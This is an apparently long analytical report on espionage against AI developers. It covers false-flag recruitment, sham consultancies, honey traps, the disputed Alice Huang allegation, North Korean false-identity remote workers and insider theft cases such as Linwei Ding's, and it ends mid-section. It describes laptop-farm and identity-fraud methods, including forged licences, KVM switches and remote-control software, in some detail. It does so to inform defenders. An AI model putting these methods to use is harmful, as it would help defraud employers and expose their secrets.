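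Yeo's own recruitment began as a false flag and stopped being one when he worked out whom he was serving. The same happened, much faster, with Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with heavy debts. In February 2017 an apparent headhunter contacted Mallory on LinkedIn and introduced him to a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory flew to Shanghai twice within about two months and came back with a phone for secret messages. The think tank story got him to the first meeting, but he soon concluded that he was dealing with Chinese intelligence. He then passed it secrets anyway, and took about $25,000 from it. He said in his defence that he had been playing along to expose the Chinese officers, but a jury convicted him in 2018, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

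Stewart Nozette, an American space scientist who had held high security clearances, believed throughout an FBI sting that he was dealing with Israeli intelligence. The FBI was already investigating him when, in September 2009, one of its employees telephoned him and claimed to be an Israeli intelligence officer. Nozette said he no longer had access to classified files but still had the information in his head. He answered written questions about American satellites and other defence secrets in return for about $11,000 in cash, left in a post office box. He had earlier advised an Israeli state-owned company, and he told the supposed officer that he had always thought the company was a front. Nozette pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011 and was sentenced to 13 years in prison. The American authorities did not accuse Israel of any wrongdoing.

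Nozette's case shows how well a false flag can work on someone who already has a country in mind. An AI developer is vulnerable in the same way because of what its engineers remember. But the FBI staged the operation, so the case does not show that a hostile service has used this version of the method on American scientists.

Court records probably understate how often recruiters fully deceive people. Prosecutors have little reason to charge someone who believed the client was genuine, and people who never learn the truth don't know they have anything to report.

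### Why the deception works

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, argues in his newsletter Spies, Lies & Cybercrime that the modern pitch succeeds because it looks like a side job, a consulting contract or interest from a recruiter who has noticed the target's talent. The target is told that he is special and underappreciated, which he may well already believe.

The pitch also resembles the lawful business of expert networks, companies that pay specialists for short calls or written answers and often do not tell them who the final client is. An engineer who has done such work, or knows colleagues who have, will not find a secretive client strange. The South Korean consultancy that courted American chip experts, allegedly for China's army, looked like one of these companies.

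Someone deceived in this way never has to decide whether to betray their country. A recruit who believes he is working for a client in Singapore can pass an interview about foreign intelligence contacts because he is answering honestly. A recruiter who admits to working for Beijing loses the patriotic, the cautious and most of those who only want money, and risks being reported to the FBI.

The cover story becomes less believable as the requests become more sensitive. If a consultancy asks a defence official for a secret document, the official has good reason to wonder why it wants one. In AI the story can last longer, because most of a developer's valuable know-how is not classified by any government, and investors and competitors would also like to know things such as why a training run failed. An engineer who reveals this is breaking a confidentiality agreement, but she may see it as a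 commercial indiscretion rather than espionage.

### What officials reported in 2026

Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, described the current version of the method in a video that the law firm Steptoe summarised in 2026. Foreign officers and their helpers use AI-generated personas and online consultancies to approach Americans. They first ask for innocuous research papers or policy analyses, then for classified data or proprietary company information. Rozhavsky said the information they want from private firms includes source code and research data.

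Recruiters evidently work on a large scale. The Five Eyes bulletin, the first of its kind that the agencies had issued jointly, concerned thousands of advertisements, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The agencies said they had identified people who took part, some of whom had faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances, but named no one. Beijing has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander", as Arab News reported in *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

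After reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad, two consultancies contacted them, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. A man who called himself William Harrison, of a firm supposedly based in Singapore, offered $300 an article plus "unlimited bonuses". When he moved to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. The other firm claimed to be in New York and sent a link to a document, asking for comments. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information, so the consultancy may have been trying to break into the reporters' files rather than recruit them.

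ICIJ also reported that researchers at a Washington think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had found dozens of web domains in 2025 with links to consultancies like those in the bulletin. Reuters covered an early part of this work that March. Max Lesser, an analyst at the foundation, had found a small group of supposed consulting and recruitment firms that shared a web server and were advertising for recently dismissed federal workers. Reuters could not establish who was behind the firms or whether they had recruited anyone.

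A shared server is good evidence that several supposedly separate firms belong to the same operation, though it does not show which government, if any, runs them. Defenders can still look for this link when the advertisements are better written. The Canadian advice includes spelling mistakes among its warning signs, but Steptoe notes that AI now makes fraudulent messages "linguistically flawless". Other Canadian warning signs should stay useful for longer, such as a company with no physical address, a payment from an unrelated account or a promise of higher pay for "non-public information".

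The bulletin lists soldiers, officials, academics and journalists among the people at risk, but not AI engineers. The agencies extend the warning to anyone with "privileged" information, and the Government of Canada mentions private companies and strategically valuable technology. There is strong evidence that recruiters use sham consultancies to target people with government secrets, but much weaker public evidence that they have targeted frontier AI developers this way.

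### Investors as cover

A founder who takes money from a fund may also be wrong about whom she is helping. Drake warned about state money hidden behind venture funds and about small, openly held stakes that make the Pentagon wary of a supplier. In 2021, he noted, the Defense Department acknowledged that Russia and China were channelling state money through venture capital firms. A hidden investor could also encourage a company to stay out of the defence market.

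Only the hidden fund resembles a false flag, because the founder must misunderstand where the money comes from. An investment can taint a company only if the Pentagon knows about it and reacts.

James Mulvenon, the chief intelligence officer of the consultancy Pamir, claims that tainting already happens. He says Chinese venture firms pick start-ups that have received Pentagon money and invest until foreign ownership passes the limit for further funding. He calls this "drafting", according to Ynet's *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*, which retells a 2025 investigation by The Times of London. Pamir sells risk assessments to companies that invest in China, so Mulvenon benefits if clients take the danger seriously.

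The same investigation reports a similar result for the head of a Silicon Valley biotechnology company, who entered a start-up contest run by Chinese organisers. They had him wear a microphone while Chinese officials watched from the back of the room. He won $50,000, which the organisers sent to his personal account instead of the company's. Soon afterwards the American authorities froze his federal funding, and he had to dissolve the company. He suspects they froze it because he had disclosed Asian investors. If he is right, an American rule caused the loss of the company, whether or not anyone in China intended it.

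A Senate committee found that six of the 25 largest recipients of a federal research programme for small businesses had "clear ties to China" and had together received nearly $180 million from the Pentagon in 2023 and 2024. This shows that such ties are common among defence start-ups, but it is weak evidence of motive, because Chinese investors have ordinary reasons to back promising American companies. Jeff Stoff, a former government analyst of China, told The Times that much of what Beijing does in this area is technically legal. If a government punished every such tie, it would make companies easier to taint, since even a tiny stake would be enough.

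### Honey traps

A honey trap is the use of romance or sex to gain access to a person or leverage over them. It can be combined with a false flag. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service for more than thirty years, describes an example in his memoir *Man Without a Face*. One of his men courted a woman who worked at NATO's military headquarters in France and told her that he worked for Danish military intelligence. She agreed to help because Denmark was an ally. When she wanted to confess to a priest, Wolf's service provided a fake priest.

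No public case from the AI industry is nearly as well documented. The most specific account comes from an engineer in Google's AI division, whom the New York Times interviewed for an investigation published on 2 December 2026. A woman approached him in a New York gym early that year and said she came from a town near his home town in California and shared his interest in climbing. He turned down her invitation to dinner, and the next day he met her again near his hotel. He reported this to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy, according to *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, Key4biz's Italian summary of the investigation.

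The second meeting makes coincidence less likely, and her knowledge of his home town and hobby suggests that someone had researched him. But these facts would also fit a stalker, a fraudster or a competitor's investigator, and Google has not published why its team suspected espionage. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reported that the Times found threats to AI companies from corporate competitors as well as from China, Russia and Persian Gulf states.

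A member of Google's security team also estimated that suspected honey traps had almost doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at the AI division. The estimate came without a starting number, so the size of the increase is unknown. It also counts suspected cases, and staff who have just been briefed on honey traps will report more. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees American companies and universities with security clearances, recorded about 2,900 foreign attempts of all kinds to get sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, only about 7% more than the year before. That count covers a different population, but it does not suggest that attempts doubled generally.

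Other stories are even weaker evidence. Mulvenon has received a large number of LinkedIn requests that he says come from the same type of young, attractive Chinese woman, but ordinary romance fraudsters use such profiles too. An unnamed former intelligence officer told The Times of London that a Russian woman had married an American aerospace engineer to spy on his field, and that such marriages were "very common". Ynet's account of these claims gives no name, court case or figure that would let anyone check them.

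### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

The best-known and most disputed allegation concerns Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips from Nvidia. She had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, had recruited her to gather information about him.

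China denies the allegation, which foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called "unsubstantiated" and a smear, according to Outlook India's *China Rejects Jensen Huang ‘Chinese Spy’ Allegations, Calls Claims A Smear*. Reuters has been unable to reach Alice Huang for comment. Megaspeed, which is under investigation over possible chip smuggling, denies any wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025, according to CBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left company in 2025, denies wrongdoing*.

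Senior American officials broadly agree on the facts but interpret them differently, according to Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*. A classified memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset. The FBI has assessed that the intelligence does not show that she is an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA holds that the reporting does not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or was passing it to China, though new evidence may emerge. Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence authorities, so contact with the ministry is weaker evidence against a Chinese executive than it would be against an American one.

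Officials from four agencies briefed congressional staff in late November. They had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed her to spy on Jensen Huang, and they thought the relationship might simply have been romantic, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in The Free Press Journal's *Love, Not Spying?*. They said that she had been in contact with the ministry during the affair, but that they had no sign she gave it anything significant. The staff did not see Rubio's memo, and officials had not ruled out that she passed on intelligence after the affair began, according to ABP Live's *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying*, which cited the New York Times. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has not concluded that she was a spy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese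 spy*.

Jensen Huang resigned over the scandal on 12 November and was back in his post on 23 November. He denied the allegation to House committee leaders on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He said he did not believe that she was a spy or that he had given her sensitive information, and that he saw "no red flags" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He said the relationship lasted from the second half of 2024 to early 2026 and that she asked for a job at Nvidia only after it had ended (The Korea Times, *Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the job would have been in government relations in China and that she did not get it. Her request is as consistent with an ordinary search for work as with an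 attempt to get inside the company.

The public evidence therefore supports an affair with a woman who was in contact with an intelligence service, which is a serious security risk. It does not establish a honey trap, in which she or someone directing her would have used the relationship to gain access or leverage.

The case also shows how warnings can fail to reach the people who need them. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes Jensen Huang's statement to the House leaders that he had never received a "defensive intelligence briefing" about her. In such a briefing, the government warns someone that a contact may be working for a foreign service. By late November, American agencies had been circulating reports on her contacts for months, but it is unclear whether they started before the affair ended. Huang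 told neither Nvidia's board nor the government about the relationship, and he said his lawyers had advised him that his security clearance form did not require him to disclose it.

### Training staff to notice

AI developers have started teaching employees about these approaches. In one OpenAI scenario, an employee takes a child to a San Francisco playground, where a stranger who has also brought a child keeps asking about work and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI also tells staff about an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman and finally a young man. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

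Much of the advice is more mundane. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. In new guidance issued in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also told employees to be careful with strangers at industry events and to avoid drinking alone in hotel bars, Key4biz reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired from American intelligence agencies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

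The training shows what companies fear, but the scenarios in its slides are not actual cases. Still, the Google engineer did what employees are taught to do in such training. He noticed a pattern, said no and told the security team, which is about as much as an employee can do.

Some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. This would penalise people for their sex and marital status and offer little protection, since married people also have affairs and have more to fear from exposure.

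Training that dwells on seduction could also leave staff less prepared for offers of paid work, an approach with a better record. Yeo and Mallory's recruiters used professional networking sites and offers of paid work rather than romance. Steptoe advises companies to teach staff in research, engineering and business development, as well as contractors abroad, to recognise and report suspicious consulting requests. An engineer who receives such an offer could reasonably ask who the final client is, why the client wants something unpublished, and whether the payment comes from the company that made the offer.

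Companies also need to hear from people who have already written a report or two for a recruiter. They have good reason to keep quiet, as the State Department employee's fear for his pension suggests, and each payment makes it harder to come forward. A developer that promises leniency for early and honest disclosure will occasionally keep someone who deserved to lose their job, but it may also learn of a recruitment before the recruit has handed over much more than a summary of public papers.

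## Workers hired under false identities

A foreign state can get one of its own workers hired at a company instead of recruiting an existing employee. A false-identity hire is a worker who gets a job under an invented, borrowed or stolen identity. Most of what the public knows about such hires comes from one North Korean programme, which places computer specialists in remote jobs at foreign companies and takes most of their pay.

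### How a false hire differs from a recruited insider

A recruited employee has usually worked honestly for some time before being recruited, so her colleagues know her habits and security software has a record of the files she normally opens. If she begins copying documents from a project that isn't hers, somebody may notice the change.

A false hire deceives the employer from the first day, so the company has no period of honest behavior to compare his later behavior with. In TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, which once hired such a worker by mistake, considers this the harder problem for defenders. But unlike a recruited employee, a false hire has to keep lying about who and where he is, and every payroll form, video call and parcel gives the company a chance to catch him.

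An applicant who exaggerates his experience under his own name is not a false-identity hire, since the company still knows whom it is employing.

### How the North Korean scheme works

North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad, many of them to Chinese cities near its border. American sanctions generally forbid companies to pay them, so they apply for jobs as Americans or as people from another acceptable country. A Justice Department (2025) indictment of a network with helpers in New Jersey describes the method in detail.

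The network first collected the identities of real Americans. Its members opened accounts with online background-check services and looked up more than 700 people. This let them test a stolen identity with the same kind of tool an employer would use later. They forged driving licences that combined a real person's name with the worker's photograph, and wrote CVs to fit advertised jobs. Shell companies with websites made the workers look like employees of American software firms.

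Once hired, the worker asked the company to send his laptop to an American address, where a paid helper kept it running. Investigators call a home full of such machines a laptop farm. The helper installed remote-control software or attached a KVM switch, a device that lets someone far away see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse. The laptop appeared to the employer to be in the United States because it was physically there. The wages went to accounts the network controlled. North Korea's government receives an estimated 85–90% of what the workers earn, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

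Six American helpers in the New Jersey case received nearly $700,000 between them. One was on active duty in the US military and held a security clearance. Kejia Wang, who managed the others, knew that the workers served North Korea, but some helpers in other networks probably do not. Recruiters typically claim to be East Asians who need a temporary American presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine, according to an FBI notice summarised in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). Helpers who believe these claims have been recruited under a false flag.

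AI has made the deception easier. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, studied a group that used at least 22 invented identities and sent up to 60 job applications a day. ITPro's *The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss* reports that during interviews, the group's members pasted transcribed questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, some of which were wrong. Others use voice changers and face-swapping software.

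In June 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to the North Korean IT worker scheme, according to Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025). The same month, Microsoft announced that it had suspended about 3,000 email accounts that such workers had created. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that workers who could not otherwise write basic code or professional English had used its Claude models to pass technical interviews and then to do the job. If that is typical, a coding test no longer shows much about a candidate's own ability.

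The FBI notice describes North Koreans who get hired and then pay freelancers a fraction of the salary to do the work. These freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, get access to the employer's code, even though the North Korean who pays them may never have met them.

### The size of the scheme

American prosecutors have steadily brought cases against the helpers, who are much easier to arrest than the workers. The table gives the prosecutors' figures for five of these cases. The figures for the November 2025 pleas appear in NE Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted*.

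| Case | Companies affected | Identities misused | Money earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christina Chapman, Arizona, sentenced July 2025 | Over 300 | 68 | Over $17 million |
| Five guilty pleas, November 2025 | Over 136 | At least 18 | Over $2.2 million |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey, sentenced April 2026 | Over 100 | At least 80 | Over $5 million |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, sentenced May 2026 | Nearly 70 | No total given | Over $1.2 million |
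| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, charged October 2026 | About 70 | No total given | Over $3 million (alleged) |

The rows overlap because Prince was also one of the five men who pleaded guilty in November. Even with this overlap, they total less than $30 million over several years, while the US Treasury says the scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Outsiders cannot check the Treasury's figure, which covers the whole scheme, but it is compatible with the smaller total because prosecutors can count only the networks they have caught.

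Estimates of how many companies have hired these workers vary just as widely. CrowdStrike, a security company that helps the FBI, counted more than 320 in the year to August 2025, an increase of 220%, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) estimated that nearly every company in the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue, had hired them, and attributed most companies' silence to embarrassment and legal uncertainty. Security companies profit from alarm about the scheme, but the victims' silence probably makes the confirmed numbers too low.

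Hiring under false identities has continued despite arrests. In September 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the company had found an average of two new cases a day that month, according to Volz in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*.

### The theft from an AI defence contractor

The case closest to AI development is in the New Jersey indictment. In early 2024, three people hired under false identities worked at the same time for an unnamed Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

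Two of them applied on the same day, 7 December 2023. One used the stolen identity of a man the indictment calls Lan Duc N. An impostor had just worked under that name for most of a year at a semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts, which paid him about $118,000. The contractor hired "Lan Duc N." on 9 January 2024 and sent his laptop to Kejia Wang's home in New Jersey. On 19 January Zhenxing Wang logged in and installed two remote-control programs. Between that day and 2 April, someone overseas downloaded technical data from the contractor's servers, including files marked as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology.

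The helpers were more careful with the third worker, "Christopher M.", whom the contractor hired in February. At first, Kejia Wang told the person hosting this worker's laptop not to install remote-control software. Three weeks later Wang had the host connect a KVM switch, and the host added the software at the end of March. The contractor dismissed "Christopher M." on 3 April, and all three workers' wages stopped around then. The three had earned about $77,000 in total, and legal fees, repairs and other losses cost the contractor about $106,000.

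The two Wangs pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced Kejia to nine years in prison and Zhenxing to seven years and eight months. Their pleas covered fraud, money laundering and, in Kejia's case, identity theft, but not the taking of the data. Eight people indicted over the scheme are still at large, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. As a result, no court has examined who wanted the files or where they went. The case shows that a false hire can reach controlled military data at an AI company within weeks, but not that North Korea chose the contractor because it worked on AI.

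### Whether frontier developers have hired such workers

No frontier AI developer appears to have said publicly that it hired a worker under a false identity, but smaller AI companies have hired such workers. The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* reports that an AI start-up hired a man whose internet address matched a known laptop farm in New Mexico, then dismissed him a day after he started. The company got its final proof when a man in Texas called to ask why it had sent him a welcome package.

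Amazon, which builds large AI models and sells cloud computing, has blocked at least 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said that such applicants increasingly seek jobs in AI and machine learning, according to a Financial Times report retold in Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa*. The figure doesn't include any applicants Amazon failed to detect, and their number can't be estimated from it.

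The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. Google, Microsoft and Meta are all in the Fortune 500, and if Axios was even roughly right about that list, some of them have probably employed such a worker. But these companies have very large workforces, and a false hire who maintains an advertising system is far from having access to the model weights.

### Wages, secrets and damage

There is very strong evidence that these workers want wages. They apply to hospitals and retailers as readily as to technology firms, and some are good at their jobs. When Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told a client that one of its employees was a North Korean operative, the client asked whether Collier was completely sure, because the man was among its best workers.

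Theft of information is also well documented, although much of it serves to raise money too. According to WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities, the FBI has reported that workers who were found out held stolen code and data for ransom, and sometimes published it. Some have threatened to kill former managers and their families. Recorded Future says that the group it studied got into at least ten organisations, recorded internal meetings and took source code, which the company interprets as being "in support of North Korean state objectives". The defence contractor's files are better evidence that North Korea wants secrets for more than money, since a state that builds missiles has an obvious use for them.

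There is much less evidence of deliberate damage. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* reports that a man hired by the security firm KnowBe4 began loading malware as soon as he received his computer. He may not have intended damage, since malware can also steal passwords, and KnowBe4 says it lost no data.

One case shows what a false hire could do. According to an indictment that the Justice Department unsealed in June 2025, an Atlanta blockchain company hired Kim Kwang Jin, a North Korean using a stolen identity, in about December 2020. In March 2022 he allegedly rewrote two of the company's smart contracts, programs that move digital money automatically, without permission and took about $740,000. He was after money and had no apparent wish to make the product fail. A worker with similar access at an AI developer could corrupt a model's training,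 though no public case shows a false hire doing so.

A job that someone takes for the salary can later serve the other two aims because it gives the same access, and in the meantime the employer's wages pay for the operation. The state already controls the worker, so it can give him a new order and avoid the slow, risky process of recruiting an ordinary employee.

North Korea also has a reason not to steal from the companies that hire its workers. Theft can expose a worker and end his income, and perhaps that of others who share the same helper. Whether theft is worth that risk depends on what he can access. The Justice Department says that individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year. That may well exceed the value of anything a worker could steal from a retailer, but a copy of a frontier developer's model weights would be worth far more, even if North Korea had to sell it to someone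 with enough chips to run the model.

A state that wanted secrets from the start would presumably prepare one excellent applicant for one well-chosen job instead of sending out 60 applications a day. A lone applicant with his own helper and a new identity would leave few of the traces that companies have learned to recognise from the North Korean cases. In the FBI video that Steptoe summarised, Rozhavsky said that some foreign actors take remote jobs to get direct access to sensitive data and systems. Steptoe's summary gives no example from AI.

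### Which checks work

Background checks do little against a stolen identity because the person they describe exists and often has a clean record. Exabeam hired a man calling himself Trevor Rothluebber after he passed a background check, a technical interview, a take-home test, a video interview and a check of his right to work. An outside verification company missed forged documents, and Exabeam did not notice that his references were fake. Afterwards, its staff saw that the ears in his driving licence photograph were oddly pixelated. A colleague's recommendation can also be worthless. In the Georgia case, a Serbian company hired one North Korean on the advice of another who already worked there.

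Interviewers can make it harder for candidates to rely on a chatbot. Povolny suggests leaving a problem vague, to see whether the candidate asks sensible questions, and changing it halfway through. He would also ask for an external camera that shows the candidate's workspace. These methods may catch someone who is reading out answers, but not a capable programmer using a stolen name or a skilled stand-in. They may also count against honest candidates who are nervous or speak English as a second language.

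Meeting the candidate in person is the strongest single check. It defeats face-swapping software and forces an impostor abroad to cross a border or find a substitute. Povolny expects employers to require it again for jobs with significant access, although he accepts that it is hard to do at scale and shrinks the pool of applicants. His company, Exabeam, sells software for detecting insiders, so he is not promoting its product by recommending meetings. However, the person who attends a single meeting may not be the one who does the work. The FBI says that North Koreans already pay Americans to attend interviews, verify false identities and give fingerprints. A company therefore has to photograph the person it meets and compare the picture with whoever appears on later calls.

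A check of the laptop's location catches a worker who connects directly from China, but laptop farms are set up to pass that check. Employers learn more by comparing the delivery address with the address on the applicant's documents. "Lan Duc N." claimed to live in California but had his laptop sent to New Jersey. People sometimes move, so a mismatch justifies a phone call rather than a rejection. Companies can also search their machines for unauthorised remote-control software. However, the contractor would have found none on the laptop of "Christopher M." if it had searched only in the first weeks, and a KVM switch can allow remote control without such software.

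Bank details are another possible clue. The wages of the contractor's second false hire, "William D.", ended up in a Shenyang trading company's account. The contractor saw only an American bank's details, so it would have had to confirm the account holder's name to notice this.

Exabeam identified the worker because the username he chose was on a list of known North Korean activity. He also behaved oddly for a new employee, and the security team isolated his laptop within hours. Monitoring new staff closely is cheap, and it makes sense when a company has no record of their normal behaviour. But Kim had worked for the Atlanta company for more than a year before the alleged theft, long enough for his daily activity to look normal. A better-prepared worker would also avoid a listed username.

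Recorded Future recommends verifying identity again after hiring, and confirming where the worker and the hardware are. If an AI developer does this at irregular times, with a live call and a task on the company's laptop, a worker abroad needs a helper who is always available and looks like the photograph on file. That is hard to keep up for someone who holds four jobs at once, but a state that cared about only one job could manage it.

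All of these checks can fail at a supplier. The FBI warns that contract work is a common way for North Korean workers to get in. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have done the background checks. In July 2026 the FBI discovered a North Korean worker at an American federal agency. *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency* (IBTimes UK) reports that experts think he more likely came through a contractor or subcontractor than through direct government hiring. Unless a frontier developer also runs its own identity checks on contractors, it could meet every engineer it employs and still give network access to someone only an agency has checked.

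## When an employee who takes secrets counts as a spy

North Korea's false hires lied about who they were, but Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI used their own names and were qualified for their jobs. American officials have still treated both cases as matters of national security, although prosecutors have not so far proved that either man worked for a foreign state.

An employee who secretly copies an AI developer's files may be obeying a foreign intelligence service, hoping for a reward from a government, preparing to join a competitor or collecting evidence of wrongdoing. These employees differ in whom they mean to benefit, but they look much the same to the company's security team, which sees someone with legitimate access moving documents somewhere they shouldn't be.

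### Four reasons to copy the same file

A directed agent takes what a state has asked for. The clearest example from a Silicon Valley company is Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter who passed on details of Saudi government critics' accounts in return for a luxury watch and large payments. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia.

Prosecutors can most easily prove that a foreign government directed an employee when they have the instructions. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, wanted fan technology from GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker. The engineer he was trying to recruit cooperated with the FBI, which could read Xu's requests as they arrived. A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022.

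Some employees steal files first and look for a backer later. They have no handler giving them instructions, so investigators have no secret messages to find. A government that offers grants, contracts and subsidised laboratories to returning engineers may attract such people without knowing they exist.

An employee who takes files to a competitor wants a better start in the new job, or perhaps just a record of their own work. Governments usually leave the companies to settle these disputes.

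Like spies, employees who disclose wrongdoing take documents without permission. Since 2016, US law has protected anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect giving the same document to a journalist. A developer that treats every unexplained download as espionage will probably deter some people from reporting real dangers.

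| Why the employee took the file | The state's part in it | Likely consequence in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign service asked for it | Gives instructions | Charge of acting as a foreign agent, and of economic espionage if the file holds a trade secret |
| The employee hopes a government will pay for it | None at the time | Charge of economic espionage if prosecutors can prove the hope, otherwise of theft |
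| It will be useful at a competitor | None | A civil suit, sometimes a charge of theft |
| It shows that the company broke the law | None | No liability for the disclosure if made in confidence to an official or a lawyer |

People's motives can change. An engineer who copied files to impress a new employer may offer them to a government if the job falls through. This matters in court because the offense under American law depends on what the person intended when they committed the theft.

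### What prosecutors have to prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. For either one, prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and that it has economic value because others don't know it. They must also prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without authorisation.

For ordinary trade secret theft under section 1832, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

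For economic espionage, section 1831 replaces those additions with a single requirement that the defendant intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". That last term includes any company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. The maximum sentence for each count is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with ten years and $250,000 for theft.

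An employee can be charged with espionage under section 1831 even if no foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled this after Ding's lawyers, trying to have the charges dismissed, argued that a state must have been involved, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The thief need not have handed anything over, and the benefit he intends need not be economic, since the legislative history also mentions reputational, strategic and tactical benefits.

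A thief can therefore commit economic espionage without ever having met a foreign official. Passing on office gossip at a foreign government's direction is not economic espionage, though the person who does it may be guilty of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

Chhabria also read the law to require proof that Ding meant to benefit China's government. Intending to benefit "China as a country" or himself would not be enough. Chhabria found it "dubious" that Ding had intended to help the Chinese government rather than himself, through an opportunity it provided. He let the case go ahead largely because an internal memo from Ding's company described marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments.

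### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential material to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and continued for about a year.

He pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Other accounts give lower figures, partly because the first indictment listed only about 500 files and not everything he took was a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the jury had just over 100 documents to consider.

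The trade secrets concerned the equipment for training models, not any trained model. They covered the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (its AI chips), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A rival could not have run a Google model with these documents, but it might have avoided some expensive mistakes in building a data centre if it could get or make suitable chips.

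### Ding's companies in China

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors for the company. Prosecutors said he owned 20% of its stock.

In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. He told Google about neither company. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document that referred to Google's computing platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard.

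While he promoted Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge several times so that he would appear to be at the office.

### How Google caught him

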